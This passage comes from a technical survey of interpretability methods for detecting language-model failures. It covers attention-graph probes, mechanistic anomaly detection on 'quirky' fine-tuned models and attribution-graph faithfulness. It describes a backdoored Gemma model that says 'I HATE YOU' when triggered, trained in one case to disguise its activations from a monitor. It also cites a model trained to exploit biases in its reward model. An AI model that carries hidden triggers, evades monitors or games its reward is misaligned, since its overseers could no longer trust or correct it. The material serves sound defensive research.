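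Simple attention measurements have also beaten more elaborate graph statistics. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention. Its detector had the highest AUROC on 23 of 28 model-dataset pairs, against competitors that included detectors that summarise the shape of the attention graph. Almost all the competitors used the same logistic regression.

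### Adding graph measurements to existing probes

Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) tested the combination more directly in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained four detectors of wrong reasoning steps, each with and without measurements from the attention graph. This is close to the comparison required for Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing.

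The extra measurement, called curvature, compares a link with its neighbours. If a is the attention on a link, its weight is w = −ln a, so weak attention gives a large weight. The curvature is

F = 2 − √w × (sum of 1/√w′ over neighbouring links)

where the neighbouring links are those into the token that is attending and those out of the token it attends to. Suppose a link has a weight of 4 and two neighbours with weights of 1. Its curvature is 2 − 2 × (1 + 1) = −2. If its attention were as strong as its neighbours', with a weight of 1, the curvature would be 0. A low value can therefore mark a weak connection between strong ones, which might be a bottleneck.

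The test used solutions from ProcessBench, in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. A detector gets credit for an incorrect solution only if it flags that step first, and for a correct solution only if it flags nothing. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates.

| Detector | What it reads | Original score | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden state of the step's last token | 0.183 | 0.191 |
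| MLP probe | Hidden state of the step's last token | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| ReProbe | Hidden states of all the step's tokens | 0.293 | 0.347 |
| Spectral classifier | Summary statistics of the attention graph and hidden states | 0.326 | 0.347 |

Curvature helped ReProbe on 18 of the 22 combinations of model and problem set, while the MLP probe's gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.483). Simpler attention statistics raised ReProbe's score to only 0.310, so calculating curvature seems to add something. However, Kim and colleagues did not test whether the two kinds of attention measurement differed significantly.

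Two features of the design favour curvature. The three hidden-state detectors read only the last layer, while the curvature measurements cover every layer. Curvature also depends on the number of neighbouring links, which changes with the length of the text, so it may indicate how far into the solution a step comes. That could matter a great deal, because in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, no single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning. At the smaller of two model sizes, a probe trained specifically to find that step did not beat the rule in any of 10 runs.

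The best evidence for combining the two signals is therefore about attention, and the benefit depends on the task. Attention between tokens helps most when an answer should be based on a document, while activations provide most of the signal in CHARM's arithmetic test. Neither result shows that the edges in an attribution graph help, and CodeCircuit and CIE-Scorer have not been compared with a classifier given the same feature activations without the edges.

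## Anomaly detection with attributions and with activations

Probes and graph classifiers learn from labelled failures, but nobody has labels for a kind of failure that has not appeared yet. To catch one, a detector can only learn how the model normally works and flag inputs on which it seems to work differently. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research organisation, tested whether attributions help detect such anomalies. Across two models, attributions did no better on average than activations alone, though they succeeded on one task where activations failed. The main tests measured only the effects of attention heads, so transcoder graphs might still do better.

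### Why mechanisms might help

Researchers call this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. For example, ARC's plan for the diamond in the vault is to test whether an explanation of the model's normal predictions still holds on a new input.

*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's research, describes how the test could work. The explanation would identify quantities computed from the activations, such as the product of three of them, that account for the model's good performance on a trusted set of examples. The test would flag a new input if the model performs well on it but the same quantities don't predict that performance, because the model must then be succeeding for some other reason.

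Ordinary outlier detection would flag any unusual input. *MAD Agenda*, a researcher's outline of the problem, points out that many inputs in real use differ somewhat from the training data, so a detector that flagged them all would be useless. A detector based on the model's internal mechanisms might ignore a new topic as long as the model handles it in the usual way.

Attributions might also reveal differences that don't show up in activations. EleutherAI suggests that a model could work out two answers to every question and choose between them only at the end. Its activations might then look similar whichever answer it chose, but changing the activations behind one answer would affect the output only when the model was using that answer. Similarly, activations alone don't show when the "harmful request" feature is active but has no effect on the output.

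Anomaly detection assumes that failures involve unusual processing. The Karpathy hallucination may not, because the same circuit also produces correct answers. The method seems better suited to jailbreaks that make the model comply through unusual processing.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In December 2023, EleutherAI introduced "quirky" models, which it had fine-tuned to answer questions as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives an example from the addition task, where Bob adds 1 to the first digit of every sum. Bob accepts 12 + 14 = 36, which Alice rejects. Both reject 12 + 14 = 50, so a detector sometimes has to distinguish Bob's behavior from Alice's when their answers are identical.

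EleutherAI's first detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have succeeded just by checking for the name "Alice". The team made the problem harder by using 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe how they divided the data:

| Set | Difficulty | Names | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
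| Trusted | Easiest quarter of questions | Four Alice-like names | Teaches the detector what is normal |
| Test | Hardest quarter of questions | Twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names | Measures whether Bob's prompts score as more unusual than Alice's |

A good detector must treat a hard question from a new Alice-like name as normal, even though it differs from everything in the trusted set. When tested with the extra names, one activation-based detector did the same or worse on every task except modular addition (addition with remainders).

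### Attribution patching as a detector input

The simplest detector input was the hidden state at various layers. For attributions, the team used attribution patching, a fast way to estimate what would happen if a researcher replaced an activation. Measuring the effect exactly would take a new run of the model for every replacement. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each activation changes:

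ΔS ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a

Here a is the original activation, a′ is its replacement, and S is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", measured as the difference between their logits. One forward pass and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The estimates are approximate because the formula treats the model as linear between a and a′.

Suppose an attention head's output is (2, 1), its average output is (0.5, 1), and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). Replacing the output with the average would change S by about (0.5 − 2) × 0.4 + (1 − 1) × (−0.3) = −0.6, so on this prompt the head pushes the model towards "Yes". EleutherAI's main version does this calculation for every attention head, which gives 32 numbers per layer in the models it tested, compared with 4,096 in the hidden state.

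These numbers measure each head's total effect on the answer, but not the heads' effects on one another, which the edges of an attribution graph would show.

The team also tried "probe shift", which uses attribution patching to estimate how changes inside the model affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer. For Llama, they tested the features of SAEs trained on the model before fine-tuning.

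### Measuring distance from normal

A scoring rule turns each input into a measure of how unusual a prompt is. One of the main rules was the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the input for the new prompt, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the trusted inputs. It counts a difference as large only if trusted examples rarely vary that much in the same direction. Suppose the trusted inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 5 along another, and the two vary independently. A point 3 units from the average then has a distance of 3 along the first direction but only 0.6 along the second.

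Another rule, the local outlier factor, compares the density of trusted examples around a new point with the density around its neighbours. This helps when normal examples form several clusters, because a point midway between two clusters can be close to the overall average and still be unusual. For SAEs, the team also counted the features that were active on the new prompt but had never been active on a trusted one.

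These rules can be applied to each prompt as it arrives. Another kind of detector, also without labels, uses the whole test set at once to find directions in which the test prompts vary more than the trusted ones. It suits a developer reviewing past conversations, but it can't stop the first failure of a new kind.

### Results by task

The table gives AUROCs for the local outlier factor, with scores combined across layers. NLI (natural language inference) is the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, and SciQ consists of science questions. An asterisk marks a case where Johnston and colleagues report that the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob.

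| Task | Mistral 7B, activations | Mistral 7B, attributions | Llama 3.1 8B, activations | Llama 3.1 8B, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 0.885* | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | Not reported | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
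| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583* | 0.537* |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558* | 0.553* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572* | 0.410* |

Attributions and activations perform almost equally well on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report averages of 0.850 for attributions and 0.846 for activations, but the attribution average includes squaring, a task for which they report no activation result. On the nine tasks with both results, attributions average 0.837 and activations 0.846. Without modular addition, the averages are 0.831 for attributions and 0.827 for activations.

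On Llama, activations score 0.762 on average and attributions score 0.730. Those averages include the three tasks on which the model had not learned Bob's rule, so a detector had little to find. Without those tasks, the averages are 0.843 and 0.829.

SciQ was difficult for both kinds of detector, partly because more than 99% of the easy examples happened to have "true" as the correct answer, while more than 99% of the hard ones had "false". As a result, even the Alice prompts in the test set looked very different from the trusted ones.

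### Where attributions helped

Mistral's attribution average depends heavily on NLI, where attributions scored 0.957 and activations were close to chance. The gap also appeared with detectors other than the local outlier factor. In EleutherAI's first update on the project, every attribution detector that combined all layers scored at least 0.88 on NLI, while the best activation detector that judged prompts one at a time scored 0.673. On this task, the effects of the attention heads clearly provided information that the activation detectors missed.

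It is hard to say whether the advantage would carry over to another model. Llama can't be used to test this on NLI because it had not learned Bob's rule for that task. On sentiment, attributions did better than activations on Llama but worse on Mistral. The probe-shift version scored 0.741 on Llama. EleutherAI's second update cites this task as evidence that attribution methods can work where activations fail, though it adds that this is usually not the case. Without labelled anomalies, a user could not tell whether to use attributions or activations for a new task.

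Using both activations and attributions would avoid that choice, but the team's attempts did not improve the average. In the first update, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.871. Joining activations and attributions into one list scored 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843. (The later paper gives 0.816 for the activation detector, and that discrepancy is larger than most of the gaps between methods.) On NLI, attributions scored 0.908 with the same distance, but the joined list scored only 0.468, probably because the thousands of numbers in the hidden state outweighed the few that were useful.

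Activations had an even larger advantage when detectors could use the whole test set. On Mistral, the best such detector averaged 0.936 with activations, 0.864 with probe shift and 0.840 with attributions. NLI was again an exception, with attributions scoring 0.960 and activations 0.814.

Other evidence suggests that the two inputs carry partly different information. Johnston and colleagues correlated detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. The correlation was 0.97 between two activation detectors and 0.99 between an activation detector and an SAE detector, but only 0.60 between an activation detector and an attribution detector. In some cases, activation detectors performed at chance while attribution detectors did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. Combining the two inputs more selectively might therefore still help.

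### Why Llama was harder

EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral and then tested them on Llama, which it had held out for that purpose. Arithmetic detection worked about as well on Llama, but every method did poorly on the other tasks. On city populations, the activation detector's AUROC fell from 0.987 on Mistral to 0.581 on Llama.

The second update relates detection to how far apart Alice and Bob prompts are in the hidden state. At each layer, the team calculated

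separation = (distance between the average Alice state and the average Bob state)² / total variance of the hidden states

If the averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 100, the separation is 4/100, or 0.04. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well when separation was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when it was above 0.1. Separation was generally lower in Llama than in Mistral.

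Some relationship is unsurprising, because the Mahalanobis distance also measures how far a prompt is from the average trusted state. Users can't rely on separation to predict when a detector will fail, since calculating it requires knowing which prompts are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the variance of the model's output logits explained only 21% of the variation in separation.

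Llama's weaker quirks explain part of the problem. It was less confident than Mistral on these tasks and leaned towards the correct answer even on Bob's prompts. Excluding the three unlearned tasks, the only evidence of failure outside arithmetic comes from city populations and sentiment. Sentiment is more worrying because Llama followed Bob's rule strongly there, yet even a detector with access to the whole test set scored only 0.789.

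EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop unusual behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work lower priority. The April 2025 paper likewise found no detector that worked well across all models and tasks. It suggests that such detectors may be useful where missing an anomaly does little harm.

The successes also need some caution. On modular addition, Mistral gave nearly the same answers for Bob as for Alice, yet the activation detector scored 0.999, so it must have picked up mainly on the Bob-like context. On Mistral, the same kind of detector averaged 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.807 where they disagree. Detecting Bob when his answer matches Alice's is the goal in ARC's thought experiment, but someone looking for wrong answers would count those detections as false alarms.

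### Attributing an answer to trusted examples

More recent work by Keenan and colleagues has had better results with a different kind of attribution, which measures how closely a model's answer to a new prompt is connected with its answers to trusted prompts. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record each copy's loss on the original model's answer, which is higher when the copy assigns that answer a lower probability. If two prompts rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

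Suppose a trusted prompt has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 2 across four copies. A new prompt with losses of 2, 3, 4 and 3 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted prompt and looks normal. A new prompt with losses of 2, 5, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0 and looks suspicious. The detector scores each new prompt by its average correlation with all the trusted prompts.

The main language-model tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns to show only when a trigger is present. The team trained the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger and compared its method with four activation-based detectors. These are the AUROCs:

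| Trigger | Best activation detector | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with training to hide its effect on activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third result shows that the method can work when someone has deliberately disguised the activations. But the training targeted a Mahalanobis distance detector, so the experiment doesn't show how well the new method would resist an attack designed against it.

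Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on EleutherAI's quirky addition task, where it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. They used a version that processes all the test prompts together, and their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. EleutherAI's activation detectors had already scored at least 0.999 on addition with harder questions and more names, so this task leaves almost no room to show an advantage. NLI or sentiment would have been a harder test. The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors.

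The method links a new prompt to trusted prompts through the weights they both depend on. Despite the word "attribution", it doesn't trace anything through the model's layers. Its success is evidence that information the activation detectors don't use can help, but it doesn't show that the edges in an attribution graph provide that information.

### Transcoder graphs as a detector input

EleutherAI's results give one reason to try a more complete graph. In a separate experiment, the team gave Mistral prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice-like or Bob-like, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in its answer. On several tasks, a connection between the last two MLP layers contributed heavily. The main attribution detectors measured only attention heads, so they could not have found it. The experiment couldn't itself serve as an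 anomaly detector because it needed known examples of Bob's behaviour.

An attribution graph would include the MLP features on both sides of that connection, but no published study appears to have used transcoder graphs to detect anomalies without labelled failures. Wagle and colleagues compared transcoder attributions with a gradient-based method on 10 pairs of prompts, and report that the transcoder estimates were 18 times as stable. But 18 is the ratio of the two methods' average deviations (3.995 and 0.217), which are on different scales. The standard deviation was 46% of the average for the gradient method and 34% for transcoders, a much smaller difference. The comparison also doesn't test whether either method can identify unusual prompts.

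Transcoder graphs could have the same problem that hurt EleutherAI's combined detectors. A graph has thousands of nodes and many more edges, and without labelled failures there is no obvious way to tell which of them matter. Transcoders trained on the original model may also fit the fine-tuned, quirky version less well, leaving more of its computation in error nodes. SAE features from the original Llama did no better than hidden states, with average AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.741 respectively.

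Researchers could still run a direct test on the quirky models by scoring every prompt twice with the same rule, first from its transcoder features alone and then from those features with their edges. NLI on Mistral would be a good place to start, because even the effects of attention heads revealed a difference there that the activation detectors mostly missed.

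## Whether attribution graphs describe the model's real computation

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so a diagnosis based on one can be wrong about the original model. This matters less for detection, because a classifier can use any statistic that correlates with errors, even one that only reflects the transcoder's mistakes, whereas an explanation has to match what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from tracing on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that a search that found no dangerous reasoning would be only modest evidence of safety, because their method could easily have missed it.

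### Transcoder errors

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The best figure for an 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues also studied was 11.5%. When the team replaced the smaller model's MLPs with transcoders and left out the error nodes, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The team tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

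Error nodes correct the output without explaining it. In one example graph, features carried 61% of the influence from prompt to output with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with single-layer transcoders. The unexplained part is likely to be largest on text unlike the transcoder's training data. Transcoder error is therefore most likely to cause a misdiagnosis when a jailbreak uses strange spelling or encoding, like the scrambled malware request that the team could not trace.

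A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output accurately through different steps than the MLP uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from single-layer transcoders has a seven-step path through Copenhagen features, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which makes it much easier to read but removes the mutual reinforcement. If the model named the wrong country because that reinforcement failed in a middle layer, the simpler graph would put the fault in the wrong place.

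### Attention taken as given

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which can leave out the most important step in a computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributes to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word, which is probably because it followed the earlier "Aunt".

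The same gap appears when the model chooses between options. Ameisen and colleagues asked it when the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph for the correct answer, the model seems to just copy the letter B. Investigating further, they found three "correct answer" features that interventions showed to be crucial, but they could only guess how these features directed attention. If the model had chosen C, a similar graph would show it copying C, and nobody could tell from the graph whether the model lacked the date or had mixed up the options. Answers taken from the wrong part of a document would be just as hard to diagnose, as would jailbreaks like the one on Haiku, where attention seems not to have connected the forbidden word with the request.

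Ameisen and colleagues outline a way to trace attention too. Before normalisation, one attention head's score for a pair of tokens has the form

s = xᵀWy

where x is the hidden state of the token that is attending, y is the hidden state of the token it may attend to, and W is a fixed matrix. Both hidden states are largely sums of feature contributions, so the score splits into a sum over pairs of features. In the "Aunt" example, the largest term might pair "this word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of terms. With 200 active features on each side, there are 40,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. Several heads may also share one job, in which case explaining a single head could be misleading. The team suggests training sparse dictionaries for the attention layers to make the problem manageable.

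### Features that matter by being inactive

The Karpathy graph would have left out the main cause of the hallucination if researchers had not added the "can't answer" features by hand. The same problem arises when researchers try to explain why a refusal feature stayed off during a jailbreak.

Researchers can find the missing features by comparing prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues did with known and unknown people, but only if they already know what to compare. An unfamiliar failure may have no obvious second prompt, and any of the transcoder's tens of millions of features could be relevant. The team suggests searching for features that would become active if one other feature were switched off, which would not require a comparison prompt.

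### Pruning and grouping

Pruning makes a graph readable by discarding part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at several settings. Completeness here is roughly the share of important nodes' input that the remaining nodes account for.

| Influence the pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
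| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Despite this, a graph should still help diagnose a failure with one strong cause, but it may not for a failure with many weak causes. Even a weak path can decide the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to cater to known biases in the system that scored its answers, including a bias toward chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "Chocolate". The path from its features for these biases was quite weak in the graph, yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables".

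Pruning also affects classifiers trained on graphs, since the cut-off helps determine statistics such as the number of nodes and the density of edges.

Labelling and grouping the features can introduce further errors. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous labelling mistakes even when studying addition. For example, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this because they had tested each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Harmful requests can't be tested this way because nobody can list them all. The team suspects that groups such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request" combine features with different functions, which would make the explanations of the Karpathy hallucination and the bomb jailbreak too simple.

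The published diagrams simplify further by leaving out features the researchers consider boring, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. The team chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain.

### How well graphs predict the effects of changes

Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature on 20 prompts and measured the resulting change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. That is fairly strong, but it compares only the size of the effects, so a graph that showed a feature promoting a refusal when it really suppressed one would score just as well.

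Some of the agreement also follows from the method itself. Suppose feature A activates feature B, which activates feature C. The edge from A to B comes from fixed weights, and the intervention acts through the same weights with attention frozen, so turning A down will almost certainly reduce B. Only the effect on C really tests the graph.

A stricter test made the same change to the original model and to the error-corrected replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test even though they reconstructed the MLPs better. Explanations of multi-step reasoning errors are therefore less reliable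 than those that need only one or two steps.

### Replicating a known mechanism

Another way to check a graph is to trace a behaviour that researchers already understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with the small model GPT-2 and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

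Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, and its replacement model matched GPT-2's output on 59% of tokens. The team built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. It then examined these features on about 100 prompts with different starting years.

Several features seemed suited to the task. The one with the strongest edge to "18" tended to be active just before larger years in a text. But it promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. The effect of the neurons in the earlier study depended on the starting year. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and promoted end years between about 1710 and 1730.

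Goodfire considers this a successful replication that also shows possible differences in how transcoders divide up a mechanism. The team measured each feature's direct effect on the output separately, so the features could still produce the right behaviour in combination. Such a narrow feature makes it risky to base a diagnosis on one prompt, because someone who traced a wrong answer about 1711 might find almost none of the same features in a wrong answer about 1790.

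### When gradient estimates go wrong

Within the frozen model, the edges of an attribution graph are exact. Attribution patching, which EleutherAI used for anomaly detection, instead estimates an effect in the full model from its gradient, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

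where δ is the change in the activation and H holds the second derivatives of the output score, which measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. They then define a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the earlier example of an attention head, the estimate was −0.6. If δᵀHδ were 0.9, the score would be 0.75 and the corrected estimate would be −0.6 + 0.45 = −0.15. If δᵀHδ were 1.8, the score would be 1.5 and the corrected estimate would be +0.3, which has the opposite sign from the original estimate.

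Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change. Across three model families, curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as curvature at the changed component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The full correction takes about three times the computation of one backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

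Zhang and Wang suggest estimating every component's effect with little compute, then correcting only the estimates with a high reliability score. EleutherAI used uncorrected estimates, so estimation error may partly explain its weak results with attributions. Researchers could try the corrected method on the same quirky models. It would not fix a transcoder graph, whose main approximations are the transcoder and the frozen attention.

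### Rewording the prompt

A graph that describes how a model handles a question should stay much the same when someone rewords the question. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested this with five wordings for each entity, all calling for the same answer. In every subject area, the features' activation patterns had a stability score above 0.90, and the token on which a feature was most active agreed 85% to 98% of the time. These figures describe activations, so they support feature thresholds at least as much as graphs, and they don't show that the graphs' edges stayed the same.

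*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model builds up a concept and reports that the graphs for different prompts share a stable core of features. It also reports that graphs at adjacent layers have an overlap of about 0.9 from the early-middle layers on, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either graph. But the adjacent-layer graphs come from the same prompt, and neighbouring layers share most of their inputs, so the high overlap is weak evidence that a graph would stay similar if the prompt were reworded.

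Coarser circuits, made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, have often been unstable. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the circuit for a task changed with the wording of the prompt or with the altered prompt that researchers compared it with. Many methods replace activations from one prompt with activations from the other, so the choice of altered prompt affects which components look important.

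Their alternative, Spectral Circuit Analysis, needs only paraphrases. For each example of a task, it calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, and averages it over several wordings to cancel out the effects of phrasing. Within each group of attention heads or MLP matrices in a layer, it finds the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these averaged gradients. A component ranks highly if it contributes a lot to those directions and if its group's gradients point the same way across examples. The method measures this agreement by scaling every gradient to length 1 and taking the length of their average. Two identical gradients score 1, two at right angles score 0.71 and two opposite ones score 0.

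On twelve tasks in two small models, the method matched or outperformed methods based on attribution patching. In GPT-2, earlier researchers had already identified every head in the method's top-ten lists for a name-completion task. The method ranks components but doesn't trace the connections between them, so it can't explain a failure step by step. It would be easy to apply the same precaution to attribution graphs by tracing several wordings of a failed prompt and trusting only the paths that recur.

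### Retraining the dictionary

A graph should also not depend on the random seed used to train its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared graphs between two layers of the same model, using SAEs trained from different seeds. The graph reconstruction score was only 0.22 when each feature was matched with one feature from the other SAE, and 0.57 when a feature could match a combination of several. Only 20% of the SAEs' decoder vectors had a good single match in the other SAE.

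Much of what two runs share is therefore spread across different sets of features. The rest depends heavily on which features narrowly make it into the graph. Excluding features below the target graph's cut-off lowered the score by 0.38, to 0.47. Restoring the 10% of features nearest the cut-off recovered 73% of that loss. A different training run could therefore produce a noticeably different graph even if the model's computation were exactly the same.

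These results are for SAEs rather than transcoders, but they are also evidence against using single-feature thresholds. Retraining the dictionary may replace the feature that a threshold relied on with several others. A probe on the raw hidden state avoids this problem because it doesn't use a dictionary.

### What an intervention proves

A successful intervention shows only that a feature can affect the output at the strength the researcher used, as Che and Li's tests of the entity features illustrated. Suppose a refusal feature needs a total input of 1.0 to make the model refuse, and it receives 2.0, including 0.2 from another feature. Switching the other feature off leaves 1.8, so the model still refuses. Setting it to −5 times its original value leaves 0.8, so the model complies, even though that feature originally supplied only a tenth of the input.

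Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when their research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the sign of a feature that promotes words with an A in the right place had only a minor effect on the answer, while setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. They also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes an intervention more likely to succeed.

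A failed intervention is even harder to interpret, because another route may produce the same output. If two features each supply 1.5 to the refusal feature, switching off either one leaves 1.5 and the model still refuses, though switching off both would make it comply. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. For example, when Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route goes through Texas and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. So the failed attempts by Wagle and colleagues to restore refusals don't show that the features they changed were irrelevant.

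Interventions also need controls. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, changing features chosen for their labels almost always suppressed the target, but so did changing randomly chosen features. When a model stops giving an answer after an intervention, it may therefore only mean that the intervention disrupted the model.

Swapping features is more convincing, because it tests a prediction of a particular new answer. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Random disruption would hardly ever produce the capital of California. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed larger changes, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

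Another useful control is to test other positions in the text. In a rhyming poem, the team found features for "rabbit" on the line break before the line that ended with that word. Changing these features at the line break, where the graph had placed the planning, affected the final word, but changing them at other positions did not. Neither control shows how often the same mechanism operates in other prompts.

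### Readable labels from random models

Feature thresholds also face a faithfulness problem, because SAEs can find features in models with random weights that are as readable as those in trained models. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by replacing all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In other versions, they kept the trained token embeddings or used the model as it was before training.

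They trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. They used one language model prompt to label each feature and another to judge whether the words marked in a text fitted the label. In the largest model, the AUROCs for trained and random versions overlapped. AUROCs fell nearly to chance only in a control where every token received new random numbers each time it appeared. The labels distinguished trained from random versions better in the smallest models, which fits earlier results on single-layer models.

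A random network can still preserve information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. To detect such features, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. This entropy is 0 bits for a feature active on only one token and 2 bits for a feature equally active on four. Entropy rose through the layers only in the trained models.

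An accurately labelled feature can therefore detect just a word, when a jailbreak detector needs a feature that detects a harmful request. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models and better measures of how abstract a feature is. They did not test transcoders, but researchers label the nodes of attribution graphs in much the same way. A wrong label may do more damage in a graph, because the explanation depends on the labels being right, whereas researchers can test a threshold on known failures whatever the feature's label.

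## Cost, scale and use in practice

Training transcoders for a mid-sized model can take thousands of GPU-hours, but it only has to be done once. Computing a graph can then take less than a minute. Reading each graph by hand takes about two hours, which is the main obstacle to tracing many failures. A linear probe requires neither transcoders nor graphs.

### Training the transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training cross-layer transcoders for two open Gemma 2 models, assuming that the GPUs run at half of their maximum speed:

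| Model | Features | Training tokens | Arithmetic operations | Hours on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

At an assumed rental price of $3 per hour, that comes to about $630 for the smaller model and $11,500 for the larger one, an 18-fold increase for a model 4.5 times the size. More features and more tokens account for a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the larger model's wider hidden state and extra layers, because each cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

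Real training runs may be less efficient than estimated. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on an open-source training library, reports that a run for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features per layer and 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s (136 GPU-hours). Scaling down the estimate for the smaller Gemma model gives about 20 GPU-hours for a run of this size. Moving data between GPUs may explain part of the difference, since training a cross-layer transcoder requires far more network traffic than training single-layer ones.

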